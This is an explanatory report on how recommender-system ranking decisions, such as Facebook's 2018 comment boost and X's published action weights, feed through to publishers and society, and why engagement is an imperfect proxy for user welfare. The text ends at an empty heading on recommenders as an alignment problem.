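# Decision architecture in recommender systems and its downstream effects on society

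## What a recommender system decides and what a downstream effect is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a pool too large for anyone to look through. It chooses what appears in Facebook, TikTok and X feeds, on YouTube's home page and in Amazon's product suggestions. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) cites figures showing that people upload 500 hours of video to YouTube and share 1.7 million items on Facebook every minute. Each user can see only a tiny fraction of this material, and the rule for selecting it affects both users and people who have never used the platform.

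A change that Facebook made in January 2018 shows how a ranking decision can affect what publishers and political parties produce. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that posts likely to inspire "back-and-forth discussion in the comments" would appear higher. Facebook measured the change's success with a point system in which a significant comment counted thirty times as much as a like. People comment a lot when they argue, and arguments rose in the feed. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that the most divisive material was going viral and that publishers now had a reason to make more of it. One BuzzFeed list, about things white people say, had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. *Facebook Tried to Make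 Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes his email, which was quoted in internal Facebook documents. According to the same documents, publishers and political parties were turning their posts toward outrage, and some European parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

The evidence for this chain is weaker for the later steps. Facebook announced the ranking change itself, and anyone could count the comments. The evidence that parties shifted their positions comes from what unnamed parties told Facebook's researchers, and BuzzFeed, which had built its business on Facebook traffic, had its own reasons to complain. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. That is true, but the ranking change could still have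 added to them.

Engagement passes along the chain. It consists of recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. A furious reply and a grateful one are both recorded as replies.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, defines recommender systems more broadly than everyday usage does. It covers any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest or prioritise information, including search results, or otherwise to set its "relative order or prominence". Even a plain newest-first list probably qualifies under that wording. A platform also has more than one recommender. Meßmer and Degeling point out that YouTube's home page, search, autoplay, related videos and Shorts section are separate technical products, so talk of "the algorithm" obscures the differences between them. Research has concentrated on social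 media. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles, of which 53 concern social media, more than any of the other three settings it covers (online retail, urban mapping and generative AI).

### From choice architecture to decision architecture

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term choice architecture in their 2008 book *Nudge* for the way options are presented, which influences what people choose. Their standard example is a school cafeteria, where whoever lays out the counter affects what the children eat, even if every dish stays available at the same price. Defaults are the best-known tool. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found that about twice as many people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt out as when they had to opt in. The number of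 options has a less dependable effect. A long list sometimes makes people less willing to choose and less happy with their choice, but the size of that effect varies greatly between situations. Order also matters, because people start at the top of a list or the near end of a counter.

In *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, Jesse and Jannach (2020) collected 87 mechanisms by which a designer can steer a choice, and observed that almost every recommender uses at least two of them simply by operating. It shows only a subset of what is available, which is a hiding nudge, and it puts that subset in some order, which is a positioning nudge. No arrangement is neutral, because a list has to begin with something. Even a feed sorted by "newest first" favours whoever posts most often.

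A feed is less clearly a *nudge* in the strict sense. For Thaler and Sunstein, a nudge leaves every option open and helps people choose better by their own standards. An airline website that steers customers toward insurance they do not need fails the second condition. A feed may fail both, because its operator may seek viewing time that the viewer later regrets, and the user cannot pick a post that the software has filtered out altogether, even with a little more effort. A recommender is therefore always choice architecture but only sometimes a nudge, so the moral approval given to nudges in public policy does not automatically extend to it.

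A recommender system also differs from an ordinary cafeteria in that it adapts to each user. It is like a counter that rearranges itself for each child, records what the child takes, and uses that record to lay out the next meal, all day, for a billion children. Facebook's *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016) describes the feed in roughly these terms. It calls the feed "subjective, personal, and unique" and explains that a user who tends to like a sister's photos will start to see her posts nearer the top. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* page, updated in June 2026, describes several machine-learning models whose inputs "change frequently as the system learns".

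A recommender system arranges items differently for each user and each visit, so nobody, including the designer, ever sees all the arrangements. An auditor therefore has to sample feeds, whereas an inspector could photograph a whole cafeteria counter. The designer sets the rule by which the software places items, rather than placing them directly, and the software keeps using that rule to produce new arrangements, in situations the designer never considered, until somebody changes it.

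That larger set of decisions has no agreed name, and "decision architecture" has no standard definition in research on recommender systems. In management writing, the term usually refers to how an organisation makes decisions. *Integrating Recommender Systems into the Strategic Decision Architecture of Organizations* (Milancovici, Veress and Bilți, 2026) uses it that way and treats recommenders as an aid to the managers of e-commerce firms. In this report, it means all the design decisions that determine what a user can see and do, including which items are eligible, the software's goal, the weight given to each signal, the order of items, the defaults, the buttons, and which behaviour the system records. Choice architecture is the part that the user encounters on the screen.

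Meßmer and Degeling describe a case that shows why the hidden part needs a name too. Until 2016, a Facebook user could like a post or do nothing, which the software recorded as a one or a zero. Facebook then added emoji reactions, including an angry face, and later counted each of these as five likes. Critics blamed this weighting for spreading misinformation and violent content, and after Facebook eventually reversed it, users received less of such material. Users could see the new emoji but not that they created new data, or that a formula gave this data more weight than likes, so an account of the screen alone would have missed most of what had changed.

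Decision architecture also includes limits on what people may post. TikTok accepted only very short videos for a long time, and many creators kept making short ones after the company relaxed the limit.

### Three orders of effect

A downstream effect is a consequence that reaches people or institutions through one or more intermediate steps after a design decision. The phrase "downstream order effects" has no canonical source, but researchers who study the environmental impact of information technology have long sorted effects by order. Hankel (2014), in *Understanding Higher Order Impacts of Green ICT*, calls the three orders direct, indirect and systemic. Erdmann, in *The Future of ICT on Environmental Sustainability*, gives examples of each, including electronic waste for the first order, more energy-efficient production for the second, and a rebound for the third, in which people travel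 more because they save time on transport.

Applied to recommenders, the scheme needs one adjustment. In the environmental version the first order comes from the mere existence of the equipment, and use comes second. A ranking rule that nobody uses has no effects worth discussing, so here the count begins with use:

- **First-order effects** are what users see and do at once. After January 2018, Facebook users saw more posts with long comment threads, and some joined in.
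- **Second-order effects** are how users, ranking models and publishers adapt. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make bad content.
- **Third-order effects** are changes in society as a whole, such as a harsher tone in politics or parties that stand for different things.

"Order" refers to the number of causal steps, regardless of an effect's size or importance. Meßmer and Degeling give an example of a risk that an auditor could test, in which a young adult in a personal crisis has a feed that fills up with material about self-harm. That is a first-order effect, and it may be far more serious than a barely detectable third-order shift in public opinion. In psychology, "order effect" has an unrelated meaning, the influence of an item's position in a list or questionnaire. Feeds produce order effects in that sense all the time because people look at the top first, and nearly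 all of those are first-order effects in the sense used here.

The order of an effect depends on which design decision one starts counting from, because the steps in the list form a loop. After publishers adapt, users see different posts, and their behavior then retrains the ranking model. An essay from the Social Science Research Council defines this kind of feedback as people and algorithms reacting to each other in ways that change the algorithm without further work by engineers.

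The count is a fairly good guide to how hard an effect is to prove. A company that wants to know whether a new ranking rule makes people comment more can give the rule to a random half of its users and compare the two halves. It can learn little from the same comparison about whether the rule has coarsened national politics, because both halves live in the same country and hear the same politicians. Pappalardo and colleagues point out more generally that in controlled experiments in social systems, what people in the treated group do also affects people in the control group.

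### Sums and emergent effects

Third-order effects come in two kinds that people often confuse. If a feed makes each of a hundred million users lose ten minutes of sleep, the loss to society is large, but it is only the sum of the individual losses, and one could discover it by studying users one at a time. An emergent effect exists only at the level of the group, so studying users one at a time would miss it. Suppose that four friends each read two books a month, all different, for a total of eight titles. A recommender then persuades each of them to read three books, the same three. Each friend now reads a wider range of books than before, but the number of titles read across the group has fallen from eight to three.

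The survey by Pappalardo and colleagues separates effects on individuals from effects on whole systems, and it allows for cases like this one by measuring diversity at both levels. Its "systemic" category is broader than emergence, however, because it also includes total consumption, which is simply a sum. The difference matters for remedies because a tool that lets individuals limit their own use can reduce a summed harm one person at a time, but the four friends could each be content and have no reason to use it.

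Simulations show that small causes may be enough to produce an emergent effect. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023) compares four recommender designs in a model calibrated on Twitter data. The simulated users had only a slight bias toward negative content, but ranking purely for engagement still overexposed them to negativity and split them into more sharply separated ideological camps than neutral circulation did. A model of this kind establishes that the mechanism can work under its assumptions about how opinions change, but other evidence is needed to determine whether it does work on real platforms, and how strongly.

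Writers are often loose with the names of the group-level conditions that critics attribute to recommenders. Pappalardo and colleagues note at least twelve definitions of polarisation in the literature, of which the two most important are affective and ideological polarisation. *Affective polarisation* is dislike of the opposing political side. Survey researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The usual score is the gap between the rating for one's own side and the rating for the other. A group's score is arithmetically a sum of private feelings, divided by the number of people, though each side's hostility also gives the other a reason for its own. *Ideological polarisation* is the distance between groups in their opinions on issues. It can grow without anyone changing an opinion. For example, if the conservatives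 in a left-wing party trade places with the progressives in a right-wing one, the parties move further apart.

The survey summarises an online experiment by Ludwig and colleagues with 750 participants, in which news recommendations had no significant overall effect on polarisation. But prolonged use of a recommender that favoured negative articles raised affective polarisation, while one with balanced sentiment brought people's opinions on issues closer together over time.

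*Fragmentation* is a decline in the information and topics that members of a society share. (Some authors, including Pappalardo and colleagues, use the word for polarisation with more than two poles.) Fragmentation and polarisation can occur separately, since people can follow different subjects without hostility towards each other, or polarise while all following the same debate.

A *filter bubble* is the state of a person whose personalised content mostly confirms what that person already likes or believes. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term around 2010. An *echo chamber* is a group whose members reinforce each other's opinions. Software creates filter bubbles, which can each affect one person alone, whereas people formed echo chambers long before there were feeds.

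### What the designers knew

An unintended effect may still have been expected. The sociologist Robert Merton distinguished intention from anticipation in his 1936 essay "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", which discusses why deliberate action so often has results that the actor did not expect. Among the causes he gave were ignorance, error and the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the immediate result so much that they do not consider the others. Later writers, and eventually Merton too, replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended", which obscured the useful category of effects that nobody wanted but somebody expected.

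Facebook foresaw some of the unwanted effects of its 2018 change. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly predicted that people would spend less time on the site, and they did. The company also warned that publishers would probably suffer, and in the first half of 2018 BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 per cent and Breitbart's by 46 per cent from the previous six months. The company seems not to have foreseen the anger at first. James Barnes, an employee who left in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had grown too complex for it to understand how the change might backfire.

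The effect was unforeseen at first, but by April 2019 a Facebook data scientist had written that political operatives and publishers relied more on negativity and sensationalism because of the recent changes, and had proposed limiting posts that travel through long chains of resharing. In spring 2020 the company weakened the relevant boost for posts about civic matters and health. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, by Stepanov's account, would not launch the change if it meant "a material tradeoff" with the company's measure of interaction. From then on, Facebook knew about the effect and tolerated it, at least outside civic and health posts. It did not announce until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

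So an effect can move from one of Merton's conditions to another without itself changing. It also matters who foresaw the effect, since a company's executives may have learned later, or been less convinced of, what its data scientists had written down in 2019. Whether an effect was foreseen affects what might help. Better forecasting and testing can catch an effect that nobody expected, but they do nothing about one that the people in charge have already measured and decided to accept. That requires a different goal or outside pressure.

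## How a feed is assembled, from the pool of posts to the screen

A goal such as bringing people closer together affects a feed only after engineers turn it into arithmetic. Most of that arithmetic happens in ranking, but the steps before and after ranking also affect what reaches the screen. In Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, Chris Meserole describes five steps that large platforms share. The platform compiles an inventory of posts, screens them against its policies, retrieves a manageable number of candidates, ranks them, and rearranges the ranking for variety. Displaying the result is a sixth step that involves its own design decisions.

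Many of the details below come from X, formerly Twitter, because it has published much of its code. Most of the figures for August 2026 are second-hand, taken from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code.

### From the pool to a shortlist

People decide which posts are eligible for a feed, without using a model. Facebook long drew mainly on posts from a user's friends and followed pages, whereas YouTube can recommend almost any public video. After TikTok succeeded with a pool open to strangers' videos, other platforms widened theirs, which could change users' feeds even if they changed no settings. According to Brookings, Mark Zuckerberg expected that by 2023 more than 30 per cent of the items in Facebook and Instagram feeds would come from accounts the user did not follow.

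Staff also write the policies on what the platform may show, and software applies them to most posts. A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, estimates whether a post is, say, spam or hate speech, and the platform stores the resulting label with the post or the account. Some labels lead to removal. Others mark "borderline" material, which the platform leaves up but does not recommend widely.

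X filters posts more strictly when they come from accounts a user doesn't follow. JOPR counts 26 checks that apply only to those posts. A filter tuned to catch nearly all spam also hides some innocent posts, and the user loses little when these come from strangers but has asked to see posts from the accounts they follow.

Even after this screening, the pool is far too large to rank, so retrieval uses a quick, rough method to cut it to a shortlist. A model represents each user and each post as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and learns from past behaviour to place users near the kinds of posts they engage with. The software then collects posts close to the user. The shortlist usually holds a few hundred posts, according to an essay on recommendation algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. X gathers a few thousand, mainly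 from a store of recent posts by followed accounts and a search across everyone else's. If retrieval misses a post, the user never sees it, and the platform records no reaction from which the model could learn that the post belonged on the shortlist.

### Predicting what the user will do

For each post on the shortlist, a ranking model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The model finds patterns in how similar users behaved towards similar posts. It learns from earlier showings of posts, for which the user's response is already known. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. A model can use such records to pick up traits that users never disclosed. Some Netflix users complained that the service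 seemed to match film thumbnails to their race, and Netflix replied that it does not ask for race. Both the complaint and the reply could be right, because viewing history correlates with race.

People choose which actions the model predicts. According to JOPR, X's list in August 2026 had about sixty entries, including replying, copying a post's link, following, muting or reporting its author, and how many seconds the user would spend looking.

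Engineers must also correct for a post's position in the feed, because people pay more attention to posts near the top. If a user reacted to the first, third and sixth posts out of ten, those reactions may reflect interest or only the posts' placement. Without a correction, the model would treat the effects of its own earlier ordering as the user's taste.

These predictions are much less accurate than the reputation of "the algorithm" suggests. According to the Knight essay, a user engages with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. Although the models are wrong about most individual showings, they do better in aggregate and can find the posts that will appeal to very many people, or the small group that will like an obscure one.

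### From predictions to a ranking score

A list of sixty probabilities does not yet put posts in order. The usual method is to give each action a weight, multiply it by the predicted probability, and add up the results:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

People set the weights for the probabilities that the model learns. To see how much the weights matter, suppose that a like has a weight of 1, a share 5 and a reply 10, and that three posts are candidates for the top of one user's feed.

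| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(share) | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a friend's news | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B, a partisan insult | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| C, an explainer | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.185 |

For post B, the first score is 1 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.58, of which replies contribute 0.50. The feed therefore shows the insult first, then the friend's news, then the explainer. If an engineer changes the reply weight to 1, the order reverses to C, A, B, even though the posts and predictions are the same. The insult ranks first whenever a reply counts for more than about 2.2 likes, so a designer need not favour replies very heavily for this to happen.

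Weights can also be negative. If the model predicted a 1 per cent chance that the user would mark B "not interested", and that action had a weight of −40, B's score would fall by 0.40 and B would drop from first place to last, even with the reply weight at 10.

Around 2010, Facebook ranked posts with EdgeRank, a formula that used no machine learning. Engineers set by hand how much a photo counted compared with a text post, wrote a rule to estimate the user's closeness to the poster, and gave newer items priority. Machine learning later took over the predictions, but people still chose the weights for actions, and Facebook changed those weights in 2018. In the Knight essay's reconstruction, the new formula also adjusted each score for closeness to the poster. If users really engaged more with friends, a model trained to predict engagement should have accounted for that without the adjustment.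 According to the essay, Facebook was deliberately giving up some immediate engagement in the hope of long-term satisfaction, which the model could not measure.

X's ranking formula multiplies the weight of each action by the chance that the particular viewer will take it, and does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. People often miss this when they read published weights. When X's figures appeared in August 2026, many users divided the weight of a report, −234, by that of a like, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, and a large weight may only make a rare action noticeable in the score. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 and the report subtracts about 0.023, so the two nearly cancel out.

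### Adjustment and display

After scoring the posts, the system adjusts their ranking before showing them. Without these adjustments, a friend who posted eight times in one morning might fill the top of the feed. According to JOPR, X keeps the full score of an author's first post, multiplies the second post's score by 0.625 and the third's by 0.4375, and lowers the multiplier for each later post to a floor of 0.25. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. This discount would reduce the score of the insult in the example from 0.58 to 0.435, which would still be the highest. Another adjustment can raise one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place, partly to test whether anyone likes it. A further step reduces the number of near-duplicates.

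Platforms also apply policy at this stage through demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people without removing it. A slightly stronger demotion can sharply reduce a post's reach. In a simulation described in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, lowering the chance that users would see a post by 10 per cent hardly changed its total reach, because enough people still shared it. Lowering that chance by 20 per cent cut its reach tenfold. The numbers depend on the simulated network, but the same effect can occur wherever posts spread by resharing. An employee who chooses a mild penalty may therefore not know how much it will reduce a post's reach.

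X selects 50 posts and displays 35. The extra posts replace any that fail a final visibility check. Software then inserts advertisements and may move ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable posts. Suggestions of accounts to follow go in the sixth slot, and any survey about the feed goes in the twelfth. A user who refreshes within three minutes may get posts from the same scored batch, so an action they took a moment earlier may seem to have no effect. While the feed is on the screen, the platform records what it displayed and what the user did, and uses these records as training data for the next round of predictions.

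### What X has published, and what it has not

Twitter first released part of its ranking code in spring 2023. PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media tools, lists the weights from that release, including 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75. If "share" means a repost, the three invented posts would score about 0.20, 0.70 and 0.13 with the first three weights, and the insult would lead by more than before.

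The code Twitter released had large gaps. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, judged the released code authentic but "highly redacted" and incomplete. A programmer told Robison (2023), a reporter for *Fortune*, that "the actual magic" lay in the machine-learning models, whose trained data Twitter had left out. According to an analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute, platforms often change their weights, and Twitter had already revised its file once. Social Media Today reported that the company did not keep its promise of regular updates after that.

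X began releasing its code again in 2026. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release in January and another every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). In the January documentation, X describes a ranking model built on the same design as Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, and a final score that is still a weighted combination of predicted actions. In May, X released more code, including the code that places advertisements.

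X published the weights on 13 August 2026 as part of a much larger release. The new codebase was roughly 10 to 15 times its former size, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also gave users who had posted at least ten times in the past month access to a file showing any visibility labels on their account or posts. In a statement quoted by Hutchinson (2026) in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, the company said it wanted people to be able to judge "whether a platform is limiting their reach".

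The weights have kept changing since. Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, gave the figures for early December 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The table compares them with PostEverywhere's list for 2023 and the August values. Most of the August values come from JOPR, but the one for "not interested" is Mick's.

| Predicted action | Spring 2023 | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
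|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | not given |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | no separate weight listed | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" or similar | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight would not change the order. Mick describes the latest change to "not interested" as an increase, which is true compared with November. Compared with August, however, its weight has fallen from about 86 times that of a like to about 79 times, because the weight of a like rose proportionally more. The weight of an ordinary reply fell from 27 times that of a like in 2023 to 10 times in August 2026.

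X apparently added the extra weight for mutual follows, meaning people who follow each other, in July 2026. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the ranking had lacked this information and that the reply section had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize" (Engadget, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, 2026). X still favored replies but tried to get more of them from mutual follows.

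In November X also introduced labels for posts designed to attract replies, shares or clicks. According to its documentation, predicted replies do not count towards the score of a post labelled as reply bait. Mick thinks this rule is probably in force but could not confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. The unofficial readings do not fully agree either. Mick counts 31 scores where JOPR found about sixty predictions, and it is unclear whether X dropped some or the two men counted different things.

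The largest remaining gap is between the published code and the running service. Several commenters on Slashdot pointed out that nobody outside X can check whether the two match, or whether employees adjust the live system separately. Outsiders also lack the behavioural records the model learns from. A researcher quoted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argued that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a political slant into the code, because it is enough for the model to have learned that anger holds people's attention. The code alone cannot settle this, since the same formula would produce different feeds from different predictions. Meserole had argued years earlier that researchers would learn more from seeing what the system recommends to whom. Facebook's model already had 12 trillion parameters, the numbers a model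 adjusts in training, and nobody can work out a feed's behaviour from those.

### The interface is part of the same system

X opens on the ranked For You feed, and users who want posts only from accounts they follow have to switch tabs. This default determines how many people the scoring formula affects and how much behavioural data the platform collects for training, even though it is not part of the formula.

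Endless scroll supplies more posts until the reader decides to stop, whereas a page with a bottom makes the reader decide whether to continue. It also lets the platform use a reader's pause on a post as a signal for ranking. In August 2026, X gave each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds added as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

Autoplay removes another decision. When a video starts only if someone clicks, the click shows that they chose it, though perhaps only because the thumbnail was good. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, then switched to expected watch time because ranking by clicks had filled the site with lurid thumbnails. With autoplay there may be no click, so the software has to infer interest from how long the video ran, which can be the same whether the viewer was absorbed or had left the room.

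TikTok's interface suits its ranking model particularly well. It shows one video at a time, so the software can link each reaction to a specific video. A grid of twenty thumbnails provides much less information about the nineteen the user did not choose. Users can also swipe away a bad suggestion in a second, which helps explain how a recommender can be wrong about most videos and still keep them content.

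Buttons determine which reactions users can express explicitly. Facebook's emoji reactions gave the company new data to weigh in its formula. On X, copying a post's link to share it with a friend carried forty times the weight of a like in August. X also records bookmarks but, according to Mick, gives them zero weight. Designers also decide how easy each button is to reach. If they hide "not interested" in a menu, fewer people will use it, and the model will have fewer examples from which to predict dislike.

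### How teams choose the weights

The formula doesn't determine whether a reply should be worth one like or ten. Teams usually settle such questions with an A/B test, the randomised comparison between groups of users described earlier. In the invented example, a company might give 1 per cent of its users a reply weight of 10 and another 1 per cent a reply weight of 1, then compare the groups after two weeks. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so any difference too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the weight.

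Managers who use a test to choose the weight still have to choose the measure of success. The higher weight will probably win if they count replies, but the lower one may win if they count the people who report posts or leave the app. They must also decide how much of one measure they will give up for another. Zuckerberg declined to weaken Facebook's boost for comments further because of this kind of trade-off.

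A two-week test cannot detect a change that takes a year. Someone who enjoys a quarrelsome feed in the first week may tire of it after six months and quit. The results also depend on the habits people bring into a test. In a seven-week experiment on X reported by Nature Asia, turning the ranked feed on changed whom people followed, but turning it off had little effect. A team that had only tested turning it off might have concluded that the feed made no difference.

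Collective effects are harder to detect, and a larger or longer test would not necessarily help, because both groups share the same publishers and politicians. Suppose a political page has a million followers, 10,000 of whom are in the group with the high reply weight, and its insults get 50 per cent more replies from that group. Total replies to the insults rise by only half a per cent, so the page's staff don't notice and keep posting as before. When the company gives the new weight to everyone, replies to insults rise by 50 per cent, and the staff notice and write more of them. The test could not measure this change in the supply of posts because it only measured how users responded to the existing supply.

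Some of the effect also spreads from one group to the other. *Producer Engagement* describes an experiment that increased the engagement some users received. Most did not change their behaviour significantly, but some spent much more time on the platform and posted more. Their additional posts can appear in the feeds of people in the comparison group. If both groups change, the difference between them will understate the new rule's effect. A shared ranking model can blur the comparison further, because it learns from the behaviour of both groups and makes predictions for both.

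Companies can reduce these problems by keeping a small group on the old rule for many months, or by assigning whole countries or tightly connected communities to one version, so that most people who influence each other are in the same group. The second method leaves far fewer units to compare, which makes small effects hard to distinguish from chance. X's code contains a different tool, which can consistently withhold a set percentage of post-and-viewer pairs for experiments. JOPR found that the default percentage was zero. Even at a higher percentage, the tool would be better for studying what a viewer does without a particular post than what publishers do under a different rule, because every publisher would still face the same rule.

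## Why engagement is an imperfect measure of what people want

Teams running A/B tests nearly always measure success by something people do. A platform can count replies and minutes, but it has little data on whether they benefited anyone. To infer benefit from behaviour, it relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. This is often reasonable, since someone who keeps buying the same bread probably likes it. But people also finish bowls of crisps they meant to leave alone, and spend an hour arguing with strangers they wish they had never come across.

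### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) defines an inversion problem as any task whose goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record, so that someone has to infer it from behaviour. The paper compares this to sonar. A submarine's crew knows only how long a sound takes to return, and needs physics to convert that time into a distance, because the speed of sound in water varies with temperature, pressure and salinity. More echoes would not help without the physics. Similarly, platforms have vast amounts of data on behaviour but lack a theory of when a click means that someone was glad to see a post.

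In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user with two selves, one impulsive and one considered. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user keeps scrolling automatically. If it doesn't, the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self also decides whether to open the app at all, and the model counts only that self's satisfaction as the user's welfare.

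The result depends on four numbers. The average post is worth v to the considered self, and spending the same time on something else would be worth W. After each post there is a chance q that the considered self still wants more. And there is a chance p that a post hooks the impulsive self, a quality the paper calls "moreishness". On average, the user enjoys 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − W from each. The considered self has then had enough, but the impulsive self keeps scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts, each of which wastes time worth W. So:

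posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform can observe how many posts a user views but not the user's welfare. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q starts at 0.9.

| Feed | p | Posts viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Better posts (q rises to 0.929) | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Moreish posts | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish posts | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
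| Any more moreish than 0.91 | above 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

In an A/B test of session length, the better posts and the moreish posts would look equally successful, since both lengthen the session from 10 posts to 14. But the better posts raise the user's welfare by 4, while the moreish ones lower it by 4. If the team keeps making posts more moreish because each change has lengthened sessions, sessions will keep getting longer until p passes about 0.91, when the user expects to lose by opening the app and stops using it. Engagement peaks exactly where welfare reaches zero, so a platform's heaviest user may be close to deleting their account.

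The problem does not depend on a profit motive. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, and a charity that re-ranked the feed by past clicks would make the same mistake. Compelling posts are not always harmful, though. If they are also better, so that v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, welfare climbs from 10 to nearly 15 before it starts to fall, and engagement is a good guide until then. The paper compares the platform to a host, who may do harm by constantly refilling the crisps but not by constantly refilling the salad bowl.

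The model assumes that people's considered preferences are their real ones. That may not hold for someone who plans to read foreign news but ends up happily watching football. The model also assumes that users know roughly what a visit is worth to them and stay away when that value is negative. If they do, a platform has at least one fairly reliable signal, which is whether people still return after several months.

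There is some evidence that feeds learn from hasty behaviour. *The Inversion Problem* describes an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In the United States, they found that the feed ranked Black friends' posts lower for White users and White friends' posts lower for Black users. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. The gaps remained after the researchers accounted for how much the content interested each user. When asked directly, users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people choose from more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. The two tools differ in other ways, but in a laboratory experiment time pressure also seemed to increase the bias.

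### When the measure becomes the target

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) states Goodhart's law as "when a metric becomes a goal, it ceases to be a good metric". The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s. The inversion problem arises as soon as anyone takes a click to mean that the user wanted the post, whereas Goodhart's law applies once a system starts choosing posts to get clicks.

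Suppose a post gets engagement partly because it is valuable to the reader and partly because it has a hook, such as an insult or a cliffhanger. In a random batch, the more valuable posts get more engagement, so engagement looks like a fair measure of value. But a feed shows only a few dozen posts out of thousands, and those at the very top tend to have unusually strong hooks as well as unusual value. This alone only makes the feed less valuable than its engagement figures suggest. If the hook also harms the reader, as moreishness does in the model, selecting strongly for engagement can leave the reader worse off than a random batch would.

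*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) analyses a general model of a system acting on a person's behalf. It proves that, under certain conditions, if the system keeps optimising a fixed measure that omits part of what the person cares about, the person eventually ends up worse off, with no limit on how much worse. The paper's remedy is for the person to revise the measure at regular intervals. Platforms do revise the weights in their measures, so the worst case does not describe them directly. But if managers judge each revision by engagement, they have no separate check on what engagement leaves out.

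*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) combines these ideas into one account. Functional misalignment is a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour the software optimises for and the human goals its predictions are meant to serve. It is called "functional" because the software works as designed. Lerman attributes the mismatch to three mechanisms: a bias in what platforms can observe, feedback loops and collective effects.

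The bias in observation arises because quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person. A model trained on behaviour therefore predicts these reactions more easily, and a feed ranked by its predictions favours posts that provoke them. Feedback loops then enlarge small early differences. Lerman's example is MusicLab, an experiment that ranked unknown songs by earlier downloads. A few songs got most of the downloads, but the most popular songs differed between identical runs, and quality predicted success poorly. When millions of people use such systems at once, collective effects appear, which Lerman says include polarisation and false impressions of what other people think.

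If this account is right, more data and better predictions will not solve the problem, because a model that predicted engagement perfectly would still optimize for the wrong thing, only more effectively. Lerman thinks transparency is worthwhile but insufficient, since people who know how a feed works still react to what it shows them.

The paper offers a framework and no new data. Its claim about hasty reactions has the most direct support, including the Facebook audit. The suggestion that polarisation and teenagers' mental health problems both stem from feeds is far more speculative, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute how much social media affects mental health.

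### Recommenders as an alignment problem

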